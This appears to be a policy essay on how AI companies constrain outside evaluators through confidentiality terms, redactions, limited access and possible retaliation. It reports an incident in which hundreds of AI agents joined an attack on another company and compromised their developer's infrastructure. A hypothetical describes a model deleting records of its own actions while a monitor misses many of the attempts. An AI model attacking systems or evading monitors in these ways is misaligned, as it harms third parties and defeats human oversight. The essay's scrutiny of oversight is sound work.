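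The definition of confidential information was also very broad, covering the outputs of unreleased models, anything the tester learned about OpenAI's business or research while doing the work, the tester's own work product, and the terms of the agreement. A tester's finding could therefore become OpenAI's confidential information as soon as the tester wrote it down. The tester couldn't freely discuss the contract with readers either. OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing these excerpts itself. Under another excerpt, confidentiality ended after two years, except for trade secrets, but two years is a long time to delay a warning about an AI model.

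Reuters saw a contract with a similar clause, which can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the AI company's consent. Technology companies typically put such clauses in contracts with the firms they work with. But an evaluator's role, unlike an ordinary supplier's, includes warning the public about its customer.

OpenAI seems to have used these powers less than the wording allowed. In 2025 it asked METR to review how it had tested the dangers of gpt-oss, its open-weight models. METR (2025) wrote that it did not change its conclusions after OpenAI's publication review of either this work or its earlier report on GPT-5.

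OpenAI asked for one material edit to METR's gpt-oss review. METR had recommended that OpenAI provide clear criteria for its risk thresholds, and had compared OpenAI's published paper with an earlier draft to discuss how the company followed up. OpenAI considers the content of such drafts confidential, so METR removed the comparison. The comparison probably would not have helped a rival or a hacker much, and it was evidence about whether OpenAI acts on outside advice. Readers know about the edit only because METR was able to disclose it.

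### The October negotiations

By October 2026, both Amodei and OpenAI had publicly promised evaluators editorial freedom. But two people familiar with the private talks told Reuters that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, because the companies worried about revealing trade secrets. As recently as October 5, more than three weeks after Amodei's essay, both were seeking strict editorial control. By October 8, the talks between Anthropic and some evaluators appeared to have changed, according to one person.

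These sources are anonymous, and nobody has published the drafts they described. But neither company fully denied their account. Anthropic said that it did not accurately characterize "all" of its discussions. The company said it had made clear in current talks with evaluators it had worked with before that they control their methods, criteria and conclusions and decide what to publish. With new evaluators, it said, it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports while the evaluators learned how its models operate and established a working relationship.

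OpenAI said it was not seeking approval rights over the full text of reports. Its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. This is clearly better than the requirement for written approval in its 2025 excerpts, though how much better depends on what still counts as confidential.

Anthropic's distinction between old and new evaluators makes some sense, because a newcomer is more likely to misread a log or reveal a secret without realizing it. But Anthropic doesn't need to approve the whole report to deal with either problem. It could respond to a misread log by commenting on the draft or publishing a rebuttal, and it could redact the secret.

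The distinction also creates a bad incentive. A new evaluator would gain the freedom to publish without approval by building a relationship with Anthropic, probably by writing several reports that Anthropic was willing to approve. Anthropic gave no date or test for when an evaluator stops being new. Faculty would presumably start as a new evaluator, and it already has to reassure readers about its parent company's business with Anthropic. A right of approval would make Faculty's reports harder to trust, and its chief executive, Marc Warner, told Reuters that evaluators "are only useful if people can trust what they report".

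### What OpenAI's assessors may publish

OpenAI's November agreements gave its assessors different access and publication terms. Apollo has published the most detail about its terms, which thezvi quotes. Apollo will publish two reports, one on whether training encouraged models to work against their developers, and one on tests, internal use and whether anyone could detect such behavior. Each will cover methods, conclusions and limitations, including the questions Apollo couldn't assess.

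OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and the reader's ability to assess them. This is a good rule, but it will be hard to enforce, because a company that dislikes a finding can usually find something confidential in the evidence for it, and nobody can easily prove which reason led to the request. The word "request" also leaves it unclear who decides if Apollo refuses.

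Apollo accepted a stricter rule for conversations with OpenAI's staff. It can publish information based on these conversations only if OpenAI formally attests to it, meaning the company confirms it as an official statement, or if Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can disclose this and explain how it limits the conclusions. OpenAI told NPR that it has a process for providing statements about things assessors learn informally.

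Employees sometimes repeat rumors, exaggerate or misremember, so attestation gives the evaluator an official statement that is firmer to quote. It also makes the company responsible for the claim if it is false. But attestation works badly for facts the company would rather not confirm. If an engineer says that a manager told her to skip a safety test, there may be no document to prove it, and the company decides whether Apollo can publish her claim. Journalists and accident investigators would look for a second witness. Apollo may be able to do the same, but OpenAI selects which employees Apollo can talk to.

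Transluce won't be able to publish results about internal-only models, according to thezvi. A company may have good reasons to keep quiet about a model it hasn't announced, but its own staff and agents may use that model for months. If Transluce finds a flaw in OpenAI's tests that shows up only in such a model, OpenAI will learn about it before the public does.

METR and Redwood accepted narrower terms in their summer test of OpenAI's monitoring system. OpenAI received the full 61-page report, while the public got only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from that summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose the redactions, according to a Reuters report on CNA. Keeping the details private made sense, because instructions for evading a monitor are useful to attackers and possibly to the models themselves. But disclosing that OpenAI had removed something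 wouldn't have helped any attacker. METR and Redwood said they expected greater transparency in future evaluations.

Mother Jones objects that in a truly independent investigation, OpenAI couldn't dictate different terms to each assessor. Some variation is sensible, since a report on security holes needs more secrecy than a report on the quality of a company's tests. However, the variation makes it hard for readers to know what to infer when an assessor doesn't mention redactions. If Apollo doesn't mention one, OpenAI probably didn't make an important one, but readers of the monitoring summary could infer nothing from the same omission.

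### How METR and Redwood wrote the Hugging Face report

The investigation of the Hugging Face attack offers the fullest public account of how a company can influence an outside report, because the investigators described the process themselves. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR conducted it with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who was on contract to METR. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they wrote that they took no payment from OpenAI. They did accept roughly $400,000 worth of free use of its models to analyze the evidence.

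Control over the text of a report doesn't help an evaluator much with questions that the contract excludes. The agreement covered seven questions about what the agents did between June 26 and July 13. In a shorter post with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) listed what it left out, including whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the security breach went, and whether OpenAI's own investigation and planned fixes were any good. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood, said the outside investigation covered "arguably not even the most important parts" of the incident, according to a New York Times report carried by The Indian Express, *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. He thought the agents' later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure was probably more important.

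OpenAI first invited the researchers to its offices from the evening of July 29 to the evening of July 31. They could study the agents' logs only there, and they stayed until 10 each night. OpenAI invited them back for August 5 and 6 to clarify how it had assembled the data and to run more experiments, and again for August 15 and 16. Over the three visits they spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth.

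Until the last visit, the researchers had worked with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they told OpenAI that their data was incomplete, it gave them a broader set of 1,196, which brought the total to about 1,300 after accounting for overlaps. If OpenAI had allowed only two days, the report would have relied on about a fifth of the transcripts it eventually used. Cotra said that their view of the incident "changed in big ways" over the six days, and that they didn't understand the complex way the agents had organized themselves until the last day.

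To find out what was still missing, the researchers picked 100 random messages between the agents and tried to trace each to a transcript. They estimated they had a bit over 90% of the relevant activity. OpenAI attested that it hadn't redacted the transcripts, and the researchers noticed no evidence that it had. They couldn't run new experiments on the main model involved because OpenAI had deactivated it after the incident.

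OpenAI agreed at the start that the researchers could describe the scope and terms of their work in general. It could redact any other non-public information, which meant nearly everything. The private report included more than 100 excerpts of the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, so the researchers paraphrased others, marking these with curly braces. OpenAI also removed some figures, part of one agent's name, and some context about how it had trained and used the main model.

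OpenAI said it made these redactions to protect its intellectual property. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI employee who is now chief scientist of the AI Now Institute, doesn't think intellectual property should be such an obstacle. She pointed out that outsiders get access to nuclear and airplane systems, whose makers also have secrets to protect. The most important redaction is probably the context about training, which could help explain why the model behaved as it did.

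The researchers and OpenAI negotiated how to describe each redaction. The researchers also stated on the first page that, except where the report noted otherwise, "OpenAI redacted no additional information that was important to our conclusions". If OpenAI had removed something important and refused to let them describe it, the researchers would have had to change this statement. This made it hard for OpenAI to hide from readers that an important fact was missing, even though it could remove the fact itself. Other evaluators should include the same kind of statement, because it doesn't require a company to reveal any secrets.

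OpenAI also gave feedback beyond redactions, and in response the researchers made corrections and changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. Some of these changes surely improved it, because OpenAI's staff knew the systems better than researchers who had visited for six days. But the report marks only the redactions in its text, with brackets, so readers can't tell whether the other changes softened its criticism.

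Wijk and colleagues acknowledged in a footnote that METR's work depends on strong working relationships with companies. They knew they might give developers a reason not to invite outsiders after future incidents, and this affected their judgment calls in drafting, editing and redacting. They still stood by their substantive claims and conclusions.

This resembles the worry of an auditor who wants next year's contract, but the motive is more sympathetic. The public will learn less if companies stop inviting investigators after serious incidents, so an evaluator might soften one report to make future investigations more likely, even without any threat from OpenAI.

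The report was still damaging to OpenAI. It told the public that about 700 of the company's agents had joined an attack on another company, and it revealed a good deal that OpenAI hadn't. This is fairly strong evidence that OpenAI did not dictate the conclusions, but weaker evidence about the tone, because no outsider has compared the drafts. Evaluators could make a company's influence easier to check by publishing its comments with the final report, or by leaving the original draft with someone both sides trust.

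OpenAI published its own report the same day, based partly on the researchers' work. OpenAI had been able to read and redact the researchers' report, but the researchers didn't see OpenAI's before it was published and had no chance to correct it.

About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release. If the terms had included Transluce's restriction on internal-only models, most of the report might never have reached the public.

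### Following one finding through the contracts

Suppose an evaluator uses an unreleased model to test a company's monitoring system. The model tries 100 times to delete records of its own actions, and the monitor misses 40 of them. The evidence is a confidential test log. An engineer also tells the evaluator that managers have known about the weakness since March. The company doesn't want any of this made public.

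| Terms | What the public would probably learn |
|---|---|
| Right to comment only | The failure rate, the test behind it and the engineer's account |
| The letter's third condition | The failure and most of the evidence, after a fixed wait; the company could remove details that would help others evade the monitor, but the board could see them |
| Apollo's terms | That the monitor is unreliable, perhaps without the figure or the log, and how the redactions limit what readers can check; if the company won't attest to the engineer's account, only that it declined |
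| Terms of the Hugging Face investigation | The conclusion in negotiated wording or, at worst, only that something important is missing |
| Terms of the monitoring test | That the evaluator found some weaknesses, with no indication of what the company removed |
| Transluce's restriction | Nothing about this result while the model stays internal |
| Written approval, as in OpenAI's 2025 excerpts | Nothing, unless the company approves |

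The engineer's account may matter most, but it is also the part most easily left out of a published report. The company can fix a monitor that misses 40% of attempts. But if managers knew about the problem in March and kept using the monitor, the public has reason to doubt their other assurances too. Under Apollo's terms, the evaluator could publish this without an attestation if it found a message or memo to prove it. OpenAI's assessors can't read the company's Slack, so limits on their access can also limit what they can publish.

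The terms also differ in what happens to a company that suppresses the finding. If the company must approve publication in writing, it can ignore the evaluator's email without consequence, because the public doesn't know the report exists. Under Apollo's terms, the company has to let readers know that it declined to confirm something, and journalists will ask what it was. A company with an innocent explanation would then have a good reason to give it.

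## Has anyone been punished for scrutinizing AI companies?

An evaluator may have a contractual right to publish a harsh report and still be afraid to use it. The company could retaliate in several ways:

- withdraw the evaluator's access, or simply never invite it back
- cut its funding
- suspend its researchers' accounts
- sue, or use a lawsuit to demand private documents
- discipline its own employees for talking to the evaluator

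AI companies have fired safety researchers, closed accounts and subpoenaed critics. They usually gave reasons other than scrutiny, and outsiders can rarely prove otherwise. No evaluation organization appears to have said publicly that an AI company cut it off because of a finding.

### The three dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang on October 1, 2026, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. The three later accused the company of retreating from its promise to evaluators. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation, which Balesni had also worked on. Wang helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases.

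The dismissals followed a leak to the news site The Information, which reported on September 1 that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI began looking for the source. The fullest account of what happened next is *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times. OpenAI suspected the three researchers of passing secrets about its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, who had helped METR with the Hugging Face report. Security officers asked them to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them had set their Signal messages to Greenblatt to disappear. A week later, OpenAI called all three into simultaneous meetings and fired them.

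OpenAI says the three researchers it fired broke clear rules on handling sensitive information. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'* quotes a company statement saying that its investigation found a breach of trust beyond what the researchers described, and that it does not fire people for raising concerns. OpenAI also said they had violated policies more than once, and not only in their work with an outside evaluation group, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), an NPR report. A spokeswoman told the Journal that OpenAI hadn't approved the use of Signal, but that this wasn't the only reason for the firings. OpenAI has not published its evidence, and employers often keep such matters private, but nobody outside the company can check the accusation without it.

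Korbak says OpenAI told him it was firing him for the way he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote, as quoted in The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni says the company told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organizations. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denies doing.

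In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to OpenAI's safety committees, Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny being the source for The Information's article. They point out that the article hurt their efforts to get AI companies to agree to limits on models whose reasoning nobody can monitor. Balesni had been working on a proposal for such limits. He says OpenAI authorized him to discuss it with Greenblatt, and that he removed company secrets before sharing it. Greenblatt also denies leaking confidential information to The Information.

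Wang's case may have little to do with evaluators. She says OpenAI told her it was firing her for repeatedly accessing an executive's email. By her account, she had received access for recruiting, had asked IT to remove it, and reported the problem within minutes of opening a sensitive message by mistake. OpenAI's spokeswoman said the company had no problem with the access itself.

Some evidence supports OpenAI's claim that it tolerates dissent. The researchers mention in their own letter that 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition for slower AI development. thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* quotes Balesni, who was still an employee when he said it, putting the chance that AI kills all humans above 10%. Korbak had posted that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and very happy that he could say so. But Korbak and Balesni say that OpenAI objected to their contact with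 outside evaluators, and a company might well tolerate public criticism more easily than private conversations it can't read.

The researchers' messages were set to disappear, so neither they nor OpenAI can use them as proof. Korbak calls the setting basic security practice in Silicon Valley. OpenAI did have a real secret to protect, and Anthropic made a similar judgment when it told its staff to share information with METR but excluded model architectures. The researchers may have broken a rule about approved channels that their colleagues also broke, and OpenAI may have enforced it harshly because it was worried about leaks. Balesni has said that part of him wishes it was "just a badly executed investigation", according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*.

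It is well established that OpenAI fired the three after a leak investigation that closely examined their contacts with an outside safety researcher. Nobody has shown publicly that they gave away secrets, or that OpenAI used the investigation as a pretext for firing them.

Twenty House Democrats wrote to Altman on October 29 to ask what the three researchers had shared, with whom, and why it justified dismissal (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*). They also asked whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups, and requested answers by November 13. The lawmakers called the researchers "apparent whistleblowers", though whether they were whistleblowers is the main question.

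The researchers had feared that OpenAI would use the firings as an excuse to drop METR. OpenAI instead signed an agreement with METR in November.

The effect on other employees could be more serious. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to talk to third parties. His claim is secondhand and he has a grievance, but it is plausible even if OpenAI's account is entirely true, because employees know that three people lost their jobs over sensitive information and don't know which conversation or message crossed the line. Evaluators depend on hearing from employees like the two who, according to the House Democrats, warned OpenAI executives months before the Hugging Face attack that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models in testing.

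OpenAI says it strongly agrees with the researchers' recommendations, including clear rules for how employees may work with outside safety organizations. thezvi argues that this proves little because OpenAI would have said it agreed either way, and that the rules will be a better test.

### Earlier firings and the exit agreements

In April 2024, OpenAI had fired two other safety researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, over alleged leaks, as Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* reported. Aschenbrenner says the alleged leak was a harmless brainstorming document he had shared with three outside researchers. He had also sent the board a memo criticizing OpenAI's security. thezvi's *OpenAI #8* summarizes his account, in which the company explicitly told him it wouldn't have fired him without the memo. This allegation is more specific than any the three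 researchers made in 2026, but it also rests on his word.

A month later, a dispute began over what employees could say after leaving. OpenAI had been asking departing staff to sign non-disparagement agreements (promises not to criticize the company), and had threatened in its exit documents to take away their vested equity (shares they had already earned) if they refused. Daniel Kokotajlo said he gave up equity to stay free to criticize OpenAI, according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*.

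OpenAI did not deny that these terms existed. Altman said he was embarrassed by them and hadn't known about them, and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. The company then released most former employees from their promises. Altman's defense may well be true, but the threat could have kept employees quiet without OpenAI ever carrying it out, because anyone who signed and said nothing would have kept their shares.

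Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* reported that in June 2024, 11 current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind published a letter saying that confidentiality agreements prevented them from voicing concerns. Anonymous whistleblowers also complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission. Whistleblowers Blog's *Following whistleblower disclosure senators demand answers from OpenAI* reports that senators asked OpenAI whether the agreements had discouraged staff from reporting risks to regulators. OpenAI replied that its policies protected employees' right to make such reports. The terms that threatened people's equity are documented, but the claim that OpenAI illegally kept staff from regulators is an allegation.

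### Lost access and missing invitations

Apollo has had the most public quarrel with a company over access. In early December 2026, its head of research, Alex Meinke, wrote on social media that OpenAI wasn't providing the access it had promised. He said OpenAI treated one part of a model's training as the whole scope of the evaluation. Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, answered that Meinke had misrepresented the access offered and that Apollo could ask for more. Chen also said he was disappointed by an attempt to influence decisions while talks were still open. Neither identified a specific request that OpenAI had refused, according to Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026).

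Nobody has reported that Apollo was penalized, and its agreement lets it explain the limits of its work publicly. A smaller evaluator could reasonably conclude from Chen's reply that complaining in public would lose it goodwill, though the reply wasn't a threat. We will learn more from whether OpenAI invites Apollo back after Apollo's reports come out.

METR's experience is encouraging in this respect. OpenAI signed the November agreement less than three months after the damaging Hugging Face report. However, METR is so well known that dropping it would have drawn press coverage, and a little-known evaluator doesn't have that protection.

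Redwood worked on both the Hugging Face report and the summer test of OpenAI's monitoring, but it isn't among the four assessors OpenAI announced in November. Redwood may not have wanted the work, or may have had nobody free to do it after Greenblatt left for METR. Nobody has claimed that OpenAI left it out as punishment. But a company could punish an evaluator by leaving it off the next list, and outsiders couldn't tell that from an ordinary omission.

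Lost funding is also hard to trace to a finding. No AI evaluator appears to have reported that a company or donor withdrew money for that reason, but a funder can let a grant expire without explanation.

### Suspended accounts

Researchers who test models without permission have feared losing their accounts, and a few have good evidence for that fear. In late 2023 and early 2024, the film artist Reid Southen showed that Midjourney, an image generator, could produce near-copies of frames from well-known films. Midjourney banned him, then banned two more accounts he opened. Its motive is inferred from the timing of the bans.

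In September 2024, OpenAI warned users by email that they could lose access for trying to make its o1 model reveal its hidden reasoning. One recipient was Marco Figueroa, who ran Mozilla's AI bug bounty programs, which pay people to find security flaws. He said the warning interfered with his safety research. OpenAI can't easily tell a researcher from a competitor or a criminal by their prompts alone, so some of these warnings are probably mistakes, but they can still make a researcher stop.

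Facebook provides a clearer precedent. Researchers at New York University ran the Ad Observatory, which collected political ads from volunteers who had installed a browser extension. In August 2021, Facebook disabled the researchers' accounts and cut off their access to its data. It said the extension violated users' privacy and cited its obligations under a settlement with the Federal Trade Commission. A senior FTC official responded that the settlement did not stop Facebook from making exceptions for good-faith research. Facebook acknowledged that the settlement hadn't required the suspensions, but it did not restore the researchers' access.

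### Subpoenas and lawsuits

In 2025, while it was fighting a lawsuit by Elon Musk, OpenAI subpoenaed several nonprofits that had criticized it. A sheriff's deputy brought one subpoena to the home of Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel. Calvin said it demanded his private messages about a California AI safety bill as well as information about Musk. Tyler Johnston, who runs the Midas Project, a small watchdog, said OpenAI wanted records of his contacts with journalists, congressional offices and former employees about the company's restructuring. He also said insurers later refused to cover his organization because of the dispute.

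OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, explained that Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's position, and that OpenAI wanted to know who was funding the groups and whether Musk was coordinating with them. Encode said Musk had no part in its work. Kwon's explanation fits the questions about money reasonably well, but it fits the request for messages about a state bill much less well. Calvin said that Encode refused to hand over its private communications and that OpenAI never replied. Even when a small organization refuses such a request, it has to pay a lawyer to do so.

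These groups were advocates, not evaluators, and nobody has reported that a frontier AI company sued an evaluator over its findings. But X, Musk's social media company, sued a research group, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, in July 2023 after the group published reports that hate speech was spreading on X. X accused the Center of collecting data improperly and sought tens of millions of dollars for lost advertising. The Center had to defend itself for eight months before a federal judge dismissed the case in March 2024, writing that it was "about punishing the Defendants for their speech". X appealed.

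### Why counting punishments understates the problem

A lack of known punishments doesn't show that a company tolerates criticism, because evaluators may soften their reports to avoid being punished. Suppose ten evaluators each find something damaging about a company that punishes critics. Nine soften their reports and appear to have good working relationships with the company, while the tenth publishes everything and loses its access. A list of punishments would contain only that one case. If the tenth evaluator had softened its report too, the list would be empty, just as it would be if the company never punished anyone.

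Evaluators seldom admit to softening a report, and some may not realize they are doing it, so METR and Redwood's footnote about not wanting to discourage future invitations is unusual. In Gujarat, the researchers found false reporting through backchecks. They would have missed it if they had only counted the auditors whom plants had fired.

A researcher could compare an evaluator's first draft with the published report by asking reviewers, who don't know which is which, to rate how serious each makes the problem sound. A consistent drop in severity after the company's comments would be suspicious, but it wouldn't be proof, because companies also correct real mistakes. The comparison would also miss anything the evaluator had softened before writing the first draft. A second team that doesn't want to evaluate the company again could catch this by examining the same evidence and writing its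 own conclusions.

One could also compare an evaluator's reports on companies whose permission it needs with its reports on models with public weights, such as DeepSeek's. But the models differ, and so does how much the evaluator can see, so a gentler report might simply describe a safer model.

Surveys could help estimate how many employees have kept concerns from evaluators out of fear. People may deny this if asked directly, so social scientists sometimes use a list experiment. Half the respondents see four ordinary statements about work and report only how many are true of them. The other half see the same four plus a fifth, such as "I kept a concern from an outside evaluator because I feared the consequences." If the first group averages 1.6 and the second 1.9, roughly 30% of people have probably kept such a concern to themselves, and no one has had to admit it individually. With 200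 people in each group, and answers that typically vary by about one item, the margin of error would be around 20 percentage points. The method would therefore be informative at a company with thousands of employees but nearly useless at an organization as small as METR, which has too few people to survey.

If every evaluator published which of its requests a company declined, as Transluce plans to do, researchers could check whether companies tend to reduce access after a harsh report. They would need several years of records, because with four assessors at OpenAI, one lost invitation could easily be a coincidence.

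## How could evaluators be protected from retaliation?

The fourth condition of the Minimum Conditions letter is that a company shouldn't penalize embedded evaluators for choosing reasonable methods, for what they discover, or for drawing conclusions the company finds unflattering. The AI Evaluator Forum specifically names "reasonable protections against retaliatory litigation" and funding that evaluators can count on even after a harsh report.

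It makes sense for the protection to cover discoveries, because evaluators may find things they weren't looking for. A team studying deception might notice in the logs that a model had entered a customer's account. The company could complain that this was outside the agreed scope, but it couldn't punish the team for noticing.

The word "reasonable" lets companies object to careless work, but it will be hard to apply because AI evaluation has few settled methods. Anka Reuel, who studies the subject at Stanford, told NPR that people haven't worked out how to evaluate even the simplest form of AI effectively. When a company complains about an evaluation, the evaluator often can't point to a professional standard, as an accountant could, and can cite only what other evaluators do.

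The condition's general wording covers lost access, but neither of the two named protections does. This gap is important because lost access is the penalty a company can impose most easily. Rumman Chowdhury of Humane Intelligence told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost", whether or not anyone says so, according to The Indian Express. The condition also covers only embedded evaluators, not a professor with an ordinary account or an employee who talks to the evaluator, and the signatories don't name anyone to enforce it.

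### What a contract could do

Companies and evaluators could write some protection into their contracts without waiting for a law. They could start with a fixed term that the company can end early only for specific causes.

The EU's audit directive already allows a company to dismiss its auditor only on proper grounds, and a difference of opinion over accounting treatment or audit procedure doesn't count. If the company dismisses the auditor before the term ends, it must explain why to the authority that oversees auditors. A contract between an AI company and an evaluator could use nearly the same terms. The company could end the work over a security breach, a hidden conflict of interest or a failure to do the job, but not over a disputed conclusion.

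A fixed term protects an evaluator only until it ends, and OpenAI's current terms are short. Apollo has four months and Transluce has six weeks, so both will probably be thinking about whether they will be invited back while they write their reports.

If a company broke the contract, a court might not help much. American judges seldom order a business to keep working with someone it no longer wants, and usually award money for what the other side lost. METR charges Anthropic nothing, so it would have lost very little money. The contract could instead fix in advance the sum the company would owe. Suppose each of METR's six people at Anthropic costs $400,000 a year, and Anthropic ends the arrangement six months early. A sum covering those six months would be $1.2 million, which could go to a shared fund, since METR doesn't take the companies' money. Anthropic would barely notice that cost,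 so a clause letting the evaluator keep its notes and publish what it has already found, under the same redaction rules as before, would probably be more useful.

If an evaluator charges a fee, as Faculty does, the company could pay the whole amount into a neutral account at the start. The evaluator would then receive the money on fixed dates, whatever it concluded. This would stop the company from withholding the last payment, but the company could still decline to renew the contract the next year, which is one reason to prefer pooled funding.

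The company could also promise not to sue over methods or findings, with exceptions for theft and deliberate leaks. Senior executives should sign the promise too, because one of them could personally sue for defamation. Even then, the company could subpoena the evaluator in a lawsuit against someone else, which is how OpenAI sought its critics' private messages in 2025. A small nonprofit would therefore want the company to pay its legal costs if it were subpoenaed.

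Many American states have anti-SLAPP laws, which let a defendant ask a judge to throw out a lawsuit aimed at public speech before it gets expensive. The Center for Countering Digital Hate used California's law against X, but still spent eight months in court before it won. These laws may help an embedded evaluator less, because the company can argue that the evaluator gave up its right to speak by signing a confidentiality agreement.

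Someone also has to settle disputes, and Transluce can appeal only within OpenAI and its foundation. A neutral arbitrator could review confidential evidence in private and decide within weeks. But arbitration is usually private, so the contract should let both sides publish the outcome.

All these clauses depend on the evaluator being willing to bring a case against a company it may want to work with again, and on the company agreeing to them. Zvi notes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that no one was forcing OpenAI to do any of this, so it could presumably have refused a clause it disliked.

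### Making companies report a change of evaluator

US securities law makes it awkward for a listed company to drop its auditor quietly. The company must report the change to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) within four business days, under Item 4.01 of a public form called the 8-K. It must disclose whether the auditor resigned, declined to continue or was dismissed, and whether the board or its audit committee approved the change.

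The company must also report disagreements with the auditor about accounting, disclosure or the scope of the audit from the previous two financial years and the months since. The rule covers any disagreement serious enough that the auditor would have mentioned it in its report if the two sides hadn't settled it. A company therefore can't avoid the rule by giving in to the auditor and firing it a month later.

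The company must then ask the old auditor for a letter telling the SEC whether it agrees with the company's account, and must normally file that letter within ten business days. The company must also allow the old auditor to answer the new one's questions about any disagreement. This makes it harder for a company to go "opinion shopping", or look for an auditor who will approve what the last one wouldn't.

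The rule has weaknesses. It doesn't require the company to give a reason for the change, and most filings report no disagreements. An auditor who wants to attract other clients may also prefer to leave without reporting a disagreement.

An AI version could apply whenever an embedded evaluation ended early, ran out without renewal, or continued with much less access. Within a few days, the company would publish a notice covering:

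- who ended the work, and whether a board committee approved
- any serious findings from the past two years, and whether the company had fixed them
- any disagreements over methods, access, redactions or conclusions, including those that the two sides had settled
- the company's reason for the change

The evaluator could publish a reply to the company's notice of dismissal, and its confidentiality agreement would have to allow this. It could also brief its successor. Requiring the company to give a reason would go further than the SEC's rule, but there are so few AI evaluators that this would add very little paperwork. Resignations should require a notice too, or a company could avoid giving one by cutting an evaluator's access until the evaluator quit.

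The SEC can punish a listed company that lies on an 8-K. Nobody would have the same power over notices about AI evaluations without a new law, but evaluators could start publishing them without one. The Forum could keep a public register, and its members could agree to file an entry whenever an engagement ended. Apollo Research has already won the right, which it calls "meta-transparency", to explain the conditions and limits of its work at OpenAI. The next contract could also let it explain how the work ended and why no further work followed.

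### Banning pressure, and letting the board hire

Form 8-K deals with what happens after an auditor leaves, while SEC Rule 13b2-2 applies during the audit. The rule forbids a company's directors and officers to lie to the auditor about anything material. It also forbids them, and anyone acting under their direction, to coerce, manipulate, mislead or fraudulently influence the auditor if they know or should know that this could make the company's accounts materially misleading.

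When the SEC adopted the current version in 2003, its examples of improper influence included offering the auditor future contracts or jobs, threatening to cancel an engagement because the auditor objected to the company's accounting, and trying to get a partner removed from the audit for the same reason.

During an AI evaluation, a company's manager might hint at a larger contract next year or threaten to close an account unless a paragraph is removed, or the company might reject a particular researcher. Transluce has agreed to let OpenAI approve the people Transluce sends and screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Those are legitimate concerns, but a company could also use this power to keep out a researcher whose last report damaged it.

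Rule 13b2-2 covers only audits of financial statements, so it doesn't protect METR or Apollo. California's SB 53 may offer some of the same protection. It forbids developers of frontier models to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models or about how they manage those risks. As worded, the ban could cover a lie to an evaluator, but not a threat.

A ban like the SEC's works best when somebody leaves evidence, such as an email containing a threat. The evaluator can't search the company's messages, so a regulator would have to. The regulator would also need to distinguish pressure from ordinary argument, since a company should be free to tell evaluators, even rudely, that they have made a mistake.

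Another approach is to take decisions about hiring and keeping evaluators away from managers. In a listed US company, the audit committee of the board hires, pays and oversees the auditor, and its members may not take consulting fees from the company. At OpenAI, the foundation board's Safety and Security Committee will get Transluce's complete, unredacted findings and can hear its complaints. Under an audit-committee model, the committee would also choose the evaluators and decide whether to keep them, so an executive couldn't drop evaluators for criticizing a project. Anthropic could give this role to its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects some of the company's directors and whose trustees hold no stake in the company.

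Letting the board hire the evaluator removes the most obvious motive for revenge, but the company still chooses who evaluates it. Directors may still want to avoid bad news, and they often rely on managers for information. Enron's audit committee did not prevent the company's accounting fraud, even though its chairman was an accounting professor and former dean of Stanford's business school.

### Safe harbors for researchers outside the company

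Researchers who test a model without asking the company have no contract with it beyond its terms of service. In a 2024 post for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Shayne Longpre of MIT and colleagues proposed that companies voluntarily make these researchers two promises. Under a legal safe harbor, a company promises not to sue over good-faith research, and under a technical safe harbor, it promises not to close or restrict the researcher's account because of that research.

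The legal promise mainly concerns two US laws. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act prohibits hacking, and Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act prohibits bypassing digital locks on copyrighted works. Companies have used the hacking law against security researchers. When the New York Times sued OpenAI over copyright, OpenAI argued that the newspaper's testing of its model amounted to hacking.

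Longpre and colleagues separate the promise not to sue researchers from the promise not to close their accounts, because a researcher who loses an account can't continue the work even if nobody sues. To qualify for either promise, researchers would have to obey the law and follow the company's rules for reporting flaws responsibly. If a dispute reached court, they would have to justify what they had done.

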